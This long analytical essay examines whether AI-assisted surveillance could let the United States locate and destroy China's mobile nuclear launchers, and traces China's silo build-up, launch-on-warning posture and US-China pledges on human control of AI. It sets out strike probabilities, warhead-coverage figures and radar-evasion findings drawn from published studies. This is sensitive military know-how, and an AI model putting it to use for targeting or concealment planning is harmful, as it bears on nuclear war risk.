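The attacker has to complete every step, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of the five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys 59 per cent of launchers. Perfect detection, identification and tracking would raise this to 81 per cent if the last two steps stayed at 90 per cent. To destroy 95 per cent of launchers, the attacker would need each step to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

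### Fifteen minutes on the road

A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 15 minutes. If an attacker last saw it 15 minutes ago, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of that position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. The true area is somewhat smaller because roads wind.

One way to destroy the launcher is to cover the whole area with nuclear explosions. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, worked out what this would take. Li, a physicist and arms control specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used an American planning figure: a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical road-mobile missile within 2.875 kilometres. Where roads are sparse, the attacker has to hit only the roads. Where they are dense, it has to cover the whole circle and allow for overlap between explosions. Li's formulas give these results for a launcher moving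 at 40 kilometres an hour:

| Time since last sighting | Distance driven | Area | Warheads, average Chinese road density | Warheads, dense roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 sq km | 1 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 10 km | 314 sq km | 9 | 19 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 sq km | 37 | 76 |

The area the attacker must cover grows with the square of the delay, so if AI cut the delay from 20 minutes to 15, the attacker would need about 44 per cent fewer warheads. But most of the delay may be flight time, which better image analysis would not shorten. Li allowed 14 minutes for a submarine-launched missile to travel 4,000 kilometres.

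Conventional weapons make the problem much harder. If a bomb can destroy a launcher within 50 metres (an illustrative figure), an attacker would need at least 40,000 bombs to cover the circle. The attacker therefore has to watch the launcher until impact and steer the weapon to it, or keep an armed aircraft overhead. AI-assisted tracking could greatly help this kind of attack, but only if the aircraft and sensors can stay within reach of the target.

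### How many of 100 launchers would survive

Suppose China has 100 launchers and the United States has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent, so the United States would still almost certainly face retaliation.

Outcomes in a real attack would be correlated, because a single cause can affect many launchers at once, such as jamming that blinds the radar satellites or a decoy that fools the identification software. AI could make correlated failures more common, because one program that examines every image repeats the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur, while a hundred analysts make different mistakes.

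Suppose the whole system has a 90 per cent chance of working well, in which case it destroys each launcher with a probability of 99 per cent. In the other 10 per cent of cases, a shared fault reduces that probability to 59 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent and the expected number of survivors is still five, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 33 per cent, and there is a one in ten chance that about 41 survive. Correlation therefore makes a first strike more of a gamble. A desperate government might be tempted by a one in three chance of complete success, and it would probably not know whether the shared fault existed until after it attacked.

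Launchers in garrison are easier targets because they are parked together in known locations. If the 100 launchers are spread evenly among ten garrisons, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying everything in each, the expected number of survivors is again five. But the attacker now needs only ten strikes to succeed, so the chance that no launcher survives is 60 per cent. With a second, independent shot at each garrison, that chance rises to 97.5 per cent. AI would add little to this attack, since the garrisons do not move.

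China could avoid this outcome by sending its launchers out early, but that decision is political as well as technical. Bracken notes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles and thinks doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to thwart. Li also advised against starting patrols in a crisis. He preferred occasionally relocating a few missiles in peacetime, in cloudy weather and without their warheads, so that the United States could never be sure where all of them were.

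### Models of the Chinese force

Li assumed about 20 DF-31 missiles, no effective Chinese early warning and an American attacker that knew every launcher's position at the start. Destroying a launcher moving on ordinary roads at 20 to 40 kilometres an hour would take between 2 and 16 warheads. Even at 90 kilometres an hour, which Li considered technically challenging for such a vehicle, it would take no more than 80. The United States then had 1,632 submarine-launched warheads of the relevant type, enough for all 20 launchers even at 80 warheads each. The force's survival therefore depended on whether the United States could find the launchers, because movement alone would not save them.

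In the rest of the study, Li found several simple ways to escape a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites. Three-storey buildings beside a road would hide a launcher from the radar about three-quarters of the time, and a road lined with trees would hide it almost completely. The radar recognised moving vehicles by their speed towards or away from the satellite, so a launcher driving across the satellite's line of sight disappeared for 36 to 100 seconds. A launcher that did this while turning at a busy junction could reappear as one truck among many. Flat panels could also reduce the launcher's radar reflection. The United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21 if the reflection fell to a fifth of normal, and 2,139 if it fell to the theoretical minimum.

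Two of Li's obstacles have weakened since 2007. Modern software should be better at recognising the same truck after it turns at a junction, and private companies now operate thousands of communications satellites, so a constellation of 2,000 no longer seems implausible. Buildings and trees still block the radar's view. Li's figure of 20 launchers is out of date. At his estimate of 8 to 16 warheads for each launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, 100 launchers would require 800 to 1,600 warheads.

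Lieber and Press modelled North Korea and were more pessimistic about whether mobile missiles would survive. They mapped the country's roads and calculated how much of them satellites and drones could see. A radar satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the peninsula could view 90 per cent of the roads on average. If the United States and its allies shared their satellites, the gap between passes could be as short as 24 minutes. Four drones circling outside North Korean territory could watch 54 per cent of the roads, and four stealthy drones inside it could get into position to identify targets on 84 per cent. Together, the eight drones would cover 97 per cent.

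These figures do not apply to China, which has about 80 times the area of North Korea and much stronger air defences. Drones offshore could not observe the deep interior, and stealthy drones would have to survive for hours over defended territory. The search would therefore depend on satellites, and a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 16 kilometres in a 24-minute gap between satellite passes. Lieber and Press also acknowledge that radar can show only that a moving target is truck-sized.

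Their results for attacks on missile silos apply more directly to China, because a silo cannot move. These attacks do not require AI. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 the most powerful type had an 80 per cent chance. Their policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts that chance at about 90 per cent. Greater accuracy also made it practical to aim several warheads at one silo, because it reduced near misses, which throw up dust that can destroy the warheads behind them.

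*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) modelled China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu, a Chinese specialist on nuclear strategy, found that retaliation was "far from assured" in these cases and concluded that China had set itself a very low standard for deterrence. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu called the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China does not need to be sure it can retaliate, as long as no opponent can be confident of destroying everything. On this view, deterrence depends on the attacker's chance of complete success, which is 0.6 per cent in the example of 100 launchers, rather than on the expected number of survivors, which is five.

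The most pessimistic recent figures come from *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper applied Wu's model to an American strike on China's forces in 2025 and 2035, with submarine-launched warheads used against the silos. China could expect no silo-based missiles to survive in the 2025 case, and only two or three in the 2035 case, even after loading its new silo fields.

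Mobile missiles did better, but only if China had already raised its alert level. The model assumes that launchers would leave their garrisons for underground sites, which gives American sensors several chances to spot them. Very few would survive a strike in peacetime. If China were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads in total. Each warhead would yield 425 kilotons, enough to devastate a large part of a city, though CSIS notes that advocates of missile defence hope to intercept an attack of this size.

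The CSIS simulation takes its detection probabilities from Wu's study, so it does not independently confirm his findings. Its result for the 2030s also assumes that American surveillance keeps improving. CSIS doubts that the United States could carry out the strike. If half of the deployed American arsenal had to stay in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use too many of the remaining warheads. Conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silo fields deep inside China, and American aircraft might not be able to loiter over Chinese territory until a launcher appeared.

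Prawdzik (2023), in *Wargame Report*, describes a more optimistic assessment of China's position by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. In two tabletop exercises about Taiwan in 2022, the center found that a larger and more varied arsenal made China's ability to retaliate more survivable and gave the Chinese teams more ways to threaten nuclear use. The two findings are compatible, since a force can become more survivable and still be weak. Tabletop exercises are also better at showing how people behave when they believe their weapons are safe than at testing whether that belief is correct.

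Actual hunts for mobile missiles have fallen well short of the 95 per cent in the example. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. CSIS cites the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green, who argue that this was a poor test because the intelligence effort and the stakes differed greatly from those of a nuclear war. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 was a better test. After years of preparation, which included smuggling drones into Iran, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS judges that the campaign blunted Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles. An attack on a nuclear-armed state that left two-thirds of its launchers intact would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

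### American programmes to find mobile missiles

The United States has wanted to be able to find mobile missiles for decades. According to Li's history of the radar satellites, the Air Force and two other agencies began Discoverer II in 1998, a plan for 24 satellites that could follow an important moving target "from birth to death". Congress ended it in 2000 because of doubts about its cost and schedule. The Pentagon's 2002 review of nuclear policy then called for real-time intelligence and precise long-range weapons for use against mobile missiles. A successor, eventually named Space Radar, was due to enter service in 2015, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2008. Pimpale reports that the first satellite of a new American radar constellation is due for launch in 2028, 30 years after Discoverer II began.

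Less is public about the software. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. Reuters reported in June 2018 that the Pentagon also had several classified programmes to develop AI that could search satellite images and other data for signs of preparations for a missile launch. One pilot project focused on North Korea. The administration wanted to more than triple one programme's budget to $83 million, which is still small by Pentagon standards. Reuters gave no measure of how well the software worked.

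Private companies now sell some of the same tools. Defense One (2026) describes how Vantor, an American satellite company, combines high- and low-resolution satellites with AI analysis. The company says this would give smaller countries targeting abilities comparable to those of larger ones. That is a sales claim, and getting useful images of a fixed target is much easier than continuously tracking a moving one. But commercial imagery has already made large construction projects hard to keep secret. CSIS notes that private researchers used it to find China's new silo fields.

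Public evidence shows that the United States wants to find mobile missiles and is spending money on it, but it doesn't show how many American forces could find. Chinese planners are similarly unsure of the number, although they may also have secret intelligence.

### Bracken's arms-race argument and the replies

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, argues that the hunt for mobile missiles is driving a new arms race. Since the 1990s nearly every nuclear-armed country except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles, because precise weapons threaten missiles that stay in one place. If AI makes mobile missiles vulnerable too, a state can compensate by building more. Bracken suggests this may explain why American intelligence forecast in 2019 that China would double its arsenal within a decade.

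Bracken also identifies a motive for the hunt that has little to do with missiles. Major powers use it as practice in combining AI, cyber operations and data analysis, and none wants to fall behind. Much of this competition is hidden in software and data centres. He compares the situation with the early 1980s, when several American technologies together created a theoretical first-strike threat and frightened Moscow into dangerous practices.

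A state that fears for its own missiles should buy more launchers, decoys and warning systems, while a state that fears falling behind should buy AI for many purposes, whether or not its rival threatens its missiles. Bracken's account fits the second motive at least as well as the first. He says that the American effort is aimed at North Korea, Iran and other places, and that China mainly wants to track ships and aircraft. China may still feel threatened, because the same satellites and software could search for its launchers.

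Horowitz replies that even good tracking would not make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and wait for the weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved. Horowitz thinks defenders of the idea place too much faith in uncertain technology if they assume that tracking and striking will become almost simultaneous, especially against an opponent that is trying to hide. The table of warheads above supports him. So does multiplying the five steps, since AI improves the first three more than the last two.

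Horowitz's argument does not refute Bracken's. It shows that a first strike would probably fail, but an arms race requires only that the potential victim cannot rule out its success. Lieber and Press explain why ruling it out is so hard. A government may not know that its concealment has failed, because the attacker has every reason to keep the discovery secret. Even if China were safe from a first strike, it might therefore have no way to confirm this.

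Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help a state hide its forces as well as help an opponent find them, by making deception more effective and increasing uncertainty in war. A state could use AI to plan movements that resemble ordinary traffic, or to test its decoys against the kind of software an opponent probably uses.

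Even simple decoys can be effective. Suppose 100 real launchers travel among 300 decoys that an attacker cannot tell apart from them. If the attacker has enough weapons to destroy 100 vehicles, it will hit about 25 real launchers and leave 75. It would need four times as many weapons to destroy all the real launchers. Li suggested using decoys before modern AI existed, and thought that some vehicles photographed during Chinese exercises might already have been carrying dummy missiles.

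Lieber and Press doubt that countermeasures will make mobile missiles as safe as they once were. The country hunting the missiles is usually richer, and many ways of hiding them create new weaknesses. Launchers that avoid using their radios are harder to find but also harder to command. Extra guards and air defences around a hiding place may draw attention to it. A convincing decoy must match a real launcher's heat, radio signals and escort vehicles as well as its shape, because an opponent with several kinds of sensor will look for all of them. This is a serious objection for North Korea but a weaker one for China, which can afford many decoys and can test them with its own satellites and AI.

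### Missile submarines

The same steps apply at sea, where detection is much harder. If pursuers lose track of a submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour, three hours later it can be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where they lost it, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres, and no roads limit where it can go.

Submarines have not always been safe, however. Lieber and Press write that the United States used underwater microphones, onshore computers and quiet attack submarines to follow Soviet missile submarines during parts of the Cold War. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that in the mid-1980s his staff could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. The Soviet Union learned of the problem in the late 1960s and needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. The US advantage depended on both sensors and signal processing, and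 AI could improve the processing. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that collected ocean data and tried to train software to track better than people do. He remains sceptical that underwater drones could make the ocean transparent, because of the power and communication problems already described.

China's missile submarines are more exposed than most. CSIS reports that China keeps one of its six Type 094 submarines on patrol at all times, but that the class is far noisier than its American and Russian equivalents. In a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine these submarines to protected waters near China, from which even their newest missile could not reach most of the United States. The submarines are vulnerable mainly because of their engineering and China's geography, and this makes China more dependent on its mobile launchers for retaliation.

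### What a large lead in AI might change

Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the strongest recent case for a disarming strike, and it does not depend on better image recognition. An attacker must suppress launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles and overcome the taboo against nuclear use. Pimpale argues that each task is physically possible, but that doing all of them at the necessary scale has always been too expensive.

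Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford a dense constellation of satellites. Their radar might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and their lasers might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites had found. The radar satellites would also look for mobile launchers, and large numbers of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

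The argument depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins any arms race. The side building interceptors wins if AI cuts their cost to $100,000 and its rival has no similar advantage. Building more silos and launchers would then help the weaker side only for a while.

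Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cost reduction look optimistic. He uses the accounts of two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for nothing, costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, including welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale replies that design and testing also account for most of the price of many components. A device that a satellite uses to find its orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. His argument is reasonable for electronics but less persuasive for rocket fuel and launches.

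The argument also holds only if the lead is large and lasting. A rival a year or two behind could soon build its own cheap decoys, drones and anti-satellite weapons, and the attacker would have to complete several enormous projects before then. Such a gap is less likely with China, which is strong in AI, than with North Korea or Pakistan. If such a gap did open, Pimpale sees little prospect of a treaty to limit the danger, because the leading country would gain nothing from one.

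Like Loss, he expects governments to react before such a system is complete, in this case by enlarging their arsenals and relying more on launch on warning. Li foresaw a smaller version of this problem in 2007. As long as Chinese leaders believed they could hide their launchers, they could store the warheads separately, which made accidents and theft less likely. If the United States merely announced that it could track the launchers at all times, and China believed it, China might start moving them around with nuclear warheads on board.

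## How China has responded to American AI and surveillance

In 2007 Li feared that China would adopt riskier practices if it believed the United States could track its launchers. Many Chinese military researchers now expect the United States to have that ability soon. China has meanwhile built hundreds of missile silos, put early-warning satellites into orbit and, according to the Pentagon, begun preparing to launch on warning. American AI may not have driven these changes, since Chinese leaders seem to have decided the scale of the build-up in 2015 and 2016, when the Pentagon had little military AI.

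### What Chinese military researchers write

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the review's main finding, which is that Chinese researchers think AI could help American forces detect, track and strike missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate after a first strike. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, the Chinese military's top research institute, wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time from "the traditional 15 to 30 minutes" to "90 seconds or less".

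That figure is their estimate of what an adversary might achieve, and nobody has measured it. It also describes how quickly Washington could decide, not how long Beijing would have to react. A missile's flight time to China doesn't depend on how quickly the order was given. Software might assemble the intelligence and draw up options in 90 seconds, but a president considering a first strike could still take a week to decide.

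The two researchers have identified a real advantage in faster decisions, which would help most against mobile launchers. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher covers about 19 kilometres during a 15-minute decision and a 14-minute missile flight. Cutting the decision to 90 seconds reduces that distance to about 10 kilometres and shrinks the area where the launcher might be by roughly 70 per cent.

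Other Chinese analysts object to AI in American NC3 itself. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, they see it as a threat to China's second-strike capability and expect China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences. Chinese authors also worry about AI in China's own forces. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) reports that two Chinese military institutes published a study in 2026 on the danger that AI will amplify false data. This danger would be a particular concern for a country that fires on warning.

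It is hard to say how far this reflects official policy. The Academy advises China's military leaders, so its researchers probably write about problems that senior officers take seriously. But researchers also write to attract funding, and some may want to alarm foreign readers about American programmes. Many read American strategists closely, so some of the fear may have started in Washington. A collection of studies about AI and nuclear weapons also cannot show whether Chinese leaders worry more about AI than about missile defence or Taiwan. Noude points out that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already find China's missiles.

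Chinese officials have spoken in more general terms. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes the state security minister, Chen Yixin, who wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI could affect strategic stability and raise the risk of miscalculation. In the reported remarks, neither official named an American system that threatens Chinese missiles. Historians have no Chinese document comparable to the KGB's secret orders of 1983, which named the Pershing II.

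### Silos, submarines and warning satellites

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, only a minority of which could strike the continental United States, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026). Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies Chinese nuclear policy, puts the current total at 620. The Federation of American Scientists gave the same figure in November 2026, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600 in July. China publishes no figures, so a difference of 20 warheads between estimates means little.

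The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. China has added about 47 warheads a year since 2019 and would have only about 810 by 2030 at that rate. It would have to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000.

The most visible part of the build-up is some 320 silos that China has dug in three desert fields since 2020. They are for solid-fuelled ICBMs, which crews can launch quickly, without fuelling them first. China has also fielded new road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2, which would make this the first test of that missile at its full range. From waters near China the JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. The Pentagon thinks the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced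 it on patrol.

China may have built missile silos, despite its fear of surveillance, because they absorb an attacker's warheads. Anyone with a commercial satellite image can find the silos, but an attacker that cannot tell full ones from empty ones has to hit them all. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed. Even the silos China leaves empty provide part of this benefit. The Pentagon said in its December 2025 annual report on the Chinese military that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos.

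The other explanation is that China intends to fire the missiles before an attack can destroy them, and for that it needs reliable early warning. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China to build a missile-attack warning system. China now has infrared satellites in high orbits and large ground radars, which pick up the missiles later in their flight. According to the same Pentagon report, the satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. (This 90 seconds has nothing to do with the Academy researchers' estimate.)

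### What launch on warning costs

Under launch on warning, China would fire its silo missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the warheads hit the silos. China could then use these missiles to retaliate, even though none survived a 2025 attack in the CSIS simulation. But Chinese leaders would have to decide within minutes, based on sensor data.

The number of minutes depends on where the attack comes from. The table uses the Pentagon's figure of four minutes for an alert, but the three minutes for assessment and five for sending the order and launching are illustrative.

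| | Land-based missile from the United States | Submarine-launched missile, 4,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Detection and alert | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Assessment | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision time | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |

China could therefore plausibly launch before American ICBMs arrived, but probably not before submarine-launched warheads did, and the CSIS simulation assumed that the United States would use those against the silos. If AI cut the assessment from three minutes to one, decision time in the submarine case would rise from two minutes to four. Chinese planners thus have a strong reason to automate assessment, the step at which a person would otherwise ask whether the alarm is real.

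The posture also removes an older safeguard. China long stored most of its warheads away from its missiles, so nobody could have fired the missiles with those warheads on a false alarm. A silo missile that must launch within minutes needs its warhead already in place.

Launch on warning also makes it easier for China to break its no-first-use pledge by accident. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* explains that the pledge commits China to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. Chinese strategists have argued that launch on warning is consistent with this. A textbook published by the Academy of Military Science in 2013 said that China could retaliate once it had confirmed an enemy nuclear launch, before the warheads landed. That reasoning holds if the warning is correct, but if it is false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it had kept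 its pledge.

It is uncertain how far China has moved toward launch-on-warning. Zhang, citing the U.S. Defense Department, says China has begun building the capability, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes an "increasing interest" in such postures. A state can have early-warning sensors and rehearse launching on warning without keeping its forces ready to fire every day. Zhang also lists readiness as one of the real limits on China's force.

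### China's own military AI

China is buying many of the capabilities that its researchers fear in American hands. The best public evidence comes from procurement. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) draws on them to describe prototypes that can track ships and identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. The PLA is also developing decision-support systems. Requests for proposals are better evidence of intentions than journal articles because they have budgets attached, though the products may arrive late or never work.

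Several Chinese studies in the New York Times review concern the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's nuclear missiles. They examine how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past an opponent's defences. This ability supports retaliation, because it makes each missile that survives an attack more likely to reach its target, but an American planner will notice that it would serve a first strike equally well.

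Chinese surveillance is less clearly aimed at nuclear forces. A country that expects to fight the US Navy near Taiwan has an obvious reason to track ships, and Bracken made the same point about Chinese priorities in 2020. Better ship tracking could also help China protect the waters where its noisy missile submarines patrol. There is little public evidence that China is trying to find American missile submarines or silos with AI, and it has no need to search for the silos because their positions are public.

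These purchases follow from a broad modernisation plan. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) describe "intelligentization", the official term for bringing AI into military operations, as a top priority of President Xi Jinping. The plan's most ambitious goal is to match or exceed the American military by mid-century, and Yuan (2026) notes that the PLA treats 2035 as a milestone. With these goals, the PLA would buy AI for surveillance and command even if its own missiles were perfectly safe.

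Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The New York Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese worries. China's concern about AI in American forces is hard to separate from its wish to catch up in AI generally, because both lead to the same purchases.

### Explanations of the build-up

One explanation for China's nuclear build-up is that it is a response to American technology. China has worried for decades that missile defence and precise conventional weapons could undermine its ability to retaliate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). If an attack with accurate weapons and good surveillance left China with 20 missiles, even a modest defence might stop most of them. With a larger force, more missiles would survive the attack and the defence would have more to intercept.

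The Carnegie Endowment itself notes that this worry, which lasted for decades, cannot on its own explain why China started building so fast when it did. Chinese experts had long agreed that the country should modernise its forces gradually, but its leaders saw no immediate external threat and had other priorities. In Carnegie's account, the leaders changed their minds as disputes with Western countries grew.

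Zhang traces the same change further back, using Chinese-language sources. He argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders considered the main adversary. In 1965, when China faced both superpowers, it planned four missiles with targets ranging from the Soviet Far East to the continental United States. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, it redirected the programme against Moscow. Once the force could strike back at Soviet cities in the 1980s, China stopped building and stopped producing fissile material, though it had almost no means of retaliating against the United States, by then a quasi-ally. Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and set the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

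Zhang's account is largely compatible with the technological one. It explains why American capabilities that had existed for years suddenly mattered, and he names their threat to the survival of Chinese forces as the strongest motive for the build-up. His best evidence is the halt in the 1980s, because a government that wanted as many weapons as possible would have kept going. A new adversary explains why China needed more missiles able to reach America, but not why it needed 320 silos instead of 100. Explaining that number depends largely on how good Chinese leaders expected American surveillance and missile defence to become.

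Zhang reports that some American officials and analysts think China wants nuclear parity with the United States, the ability to coerce its neighbours, or a force for limited nuclear war. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) ranks China's rise among the greatest challenges to American leadership since the Second World War. By contrast, *Raising the Minimum* (Goldstein, 2022) argues that China is not seeking numerical superiority, and attributes the build-up at least partly to worsening relations and to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine.

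Even if China had 1,000 warheads in 2030 and kept adding 95 a year, it would not reach the American figure of 1,800 until about 2038, and that figure excludes warheads in storage. Zhang considers parity impossible for China. That may be too strong given the country's industrial capacity, but nothing China has built so far can be explained only by a pursuit of parity.

The argument about Taiwan is harder to dismiss because it fits the same evidence. If China could be sure of retaliating, an American president would have more reason to stay out of a war over the island, and nuclear threats against China would be less effective. Chinese teams in the 2022 tabletop exercises found that a larger arsenal gave them more options for making their own threats. Chinese leaders could seek both survival and leverage with the same force. Even if they built it only to survive a first strike, it would give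 them leverage that American planners have to prepare for.

Official Chinese explanations do not make clear how far China is responding to American AI and surveillance. A white paper of November 2025 says that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and never engages in a nuclear arms race. That minimum rises with the threat, so the phrase could describe an arsenal of either 300 or 3,000 warheads.

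The timing largely rules out AI as the origin of the build-up. Zhang dates the decision on its scale to a year or two before the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video. China might have anticipated the technology, but older American efforts are a simpler explanation. By 2002 the Pentagon had openly stated a policy of hunting mobile missiles, and the United States had announced that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Launch on warning was already in the Academy's 2013 textbook, so the idea cannot have come from fear of AI.

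AI is more likely to affect what China does next. Jamestown reports that Chinese analysts already cite AI in American NC3 as a reason for a stronger deterrent, and The New York Times concludes that such fears could make China less willing to limit its arsenal. Zhang predicts that the final size of the build-up will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce that the United States builds. This will be hard to test because the United States is planning a nationwide missile defence, Golden Dome. If China keeps building, it could be responding to that defence, as Zhang predicts, or seeking parity, as others suspect.

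### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first such statement. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. Within weeks of the meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) wrote in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing AI in nuclear command would require more than having a person at the final step. Noude reports that no official talks on the subject followed.

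Unofficial talks went further. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts whose discussions help inform both governments. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might not be able to tell that the attack was unintended.

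Jiang wanted explicit bans on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. He also asked for protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without that definition, a country could claim to meet the standard by having an officer press a button whenever the software recommends it.

He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would answer. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and Freeman says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has agreed a response, which may take days. An exchange between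 two automated cyber defences could be over in minutes, so a hotline would help only if Beijing also allowed the officer on duty to speak without waiting for the leadership.

Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. Both remain wary of restraints that could slow their own technology, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). President Donald Trump has warned that broad limits could give China an advantage, and Beijing regards many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Later that month, though, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement is close to part of what Jiang had asked for.

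The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, the new understanding is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer, because "major" and "involved" can be interpreted in many ways.

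The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. It mentions no agreement on military operations. It describes a plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but "strategic stability" here refers to relations in general, including trade and drug enforcement. Putin joined the two leaders the same day for a declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and did not mention AI. For now, the evidence for the military pledge is Bessent's description, and neither side has explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi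 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Even a clear and binding pledge would not limit the use of AI in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). As the Arms Control Association stresses, American doctrine separates the president's authority over nuclear weapons from the wider network that informs the president and transmits orders. The 2024 statement covers only that authority. AI could find a launcher, identify it, follow it for a week and recommend a weapon, and the United States would still honor the pledge as long as a president gave the order. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, told The New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

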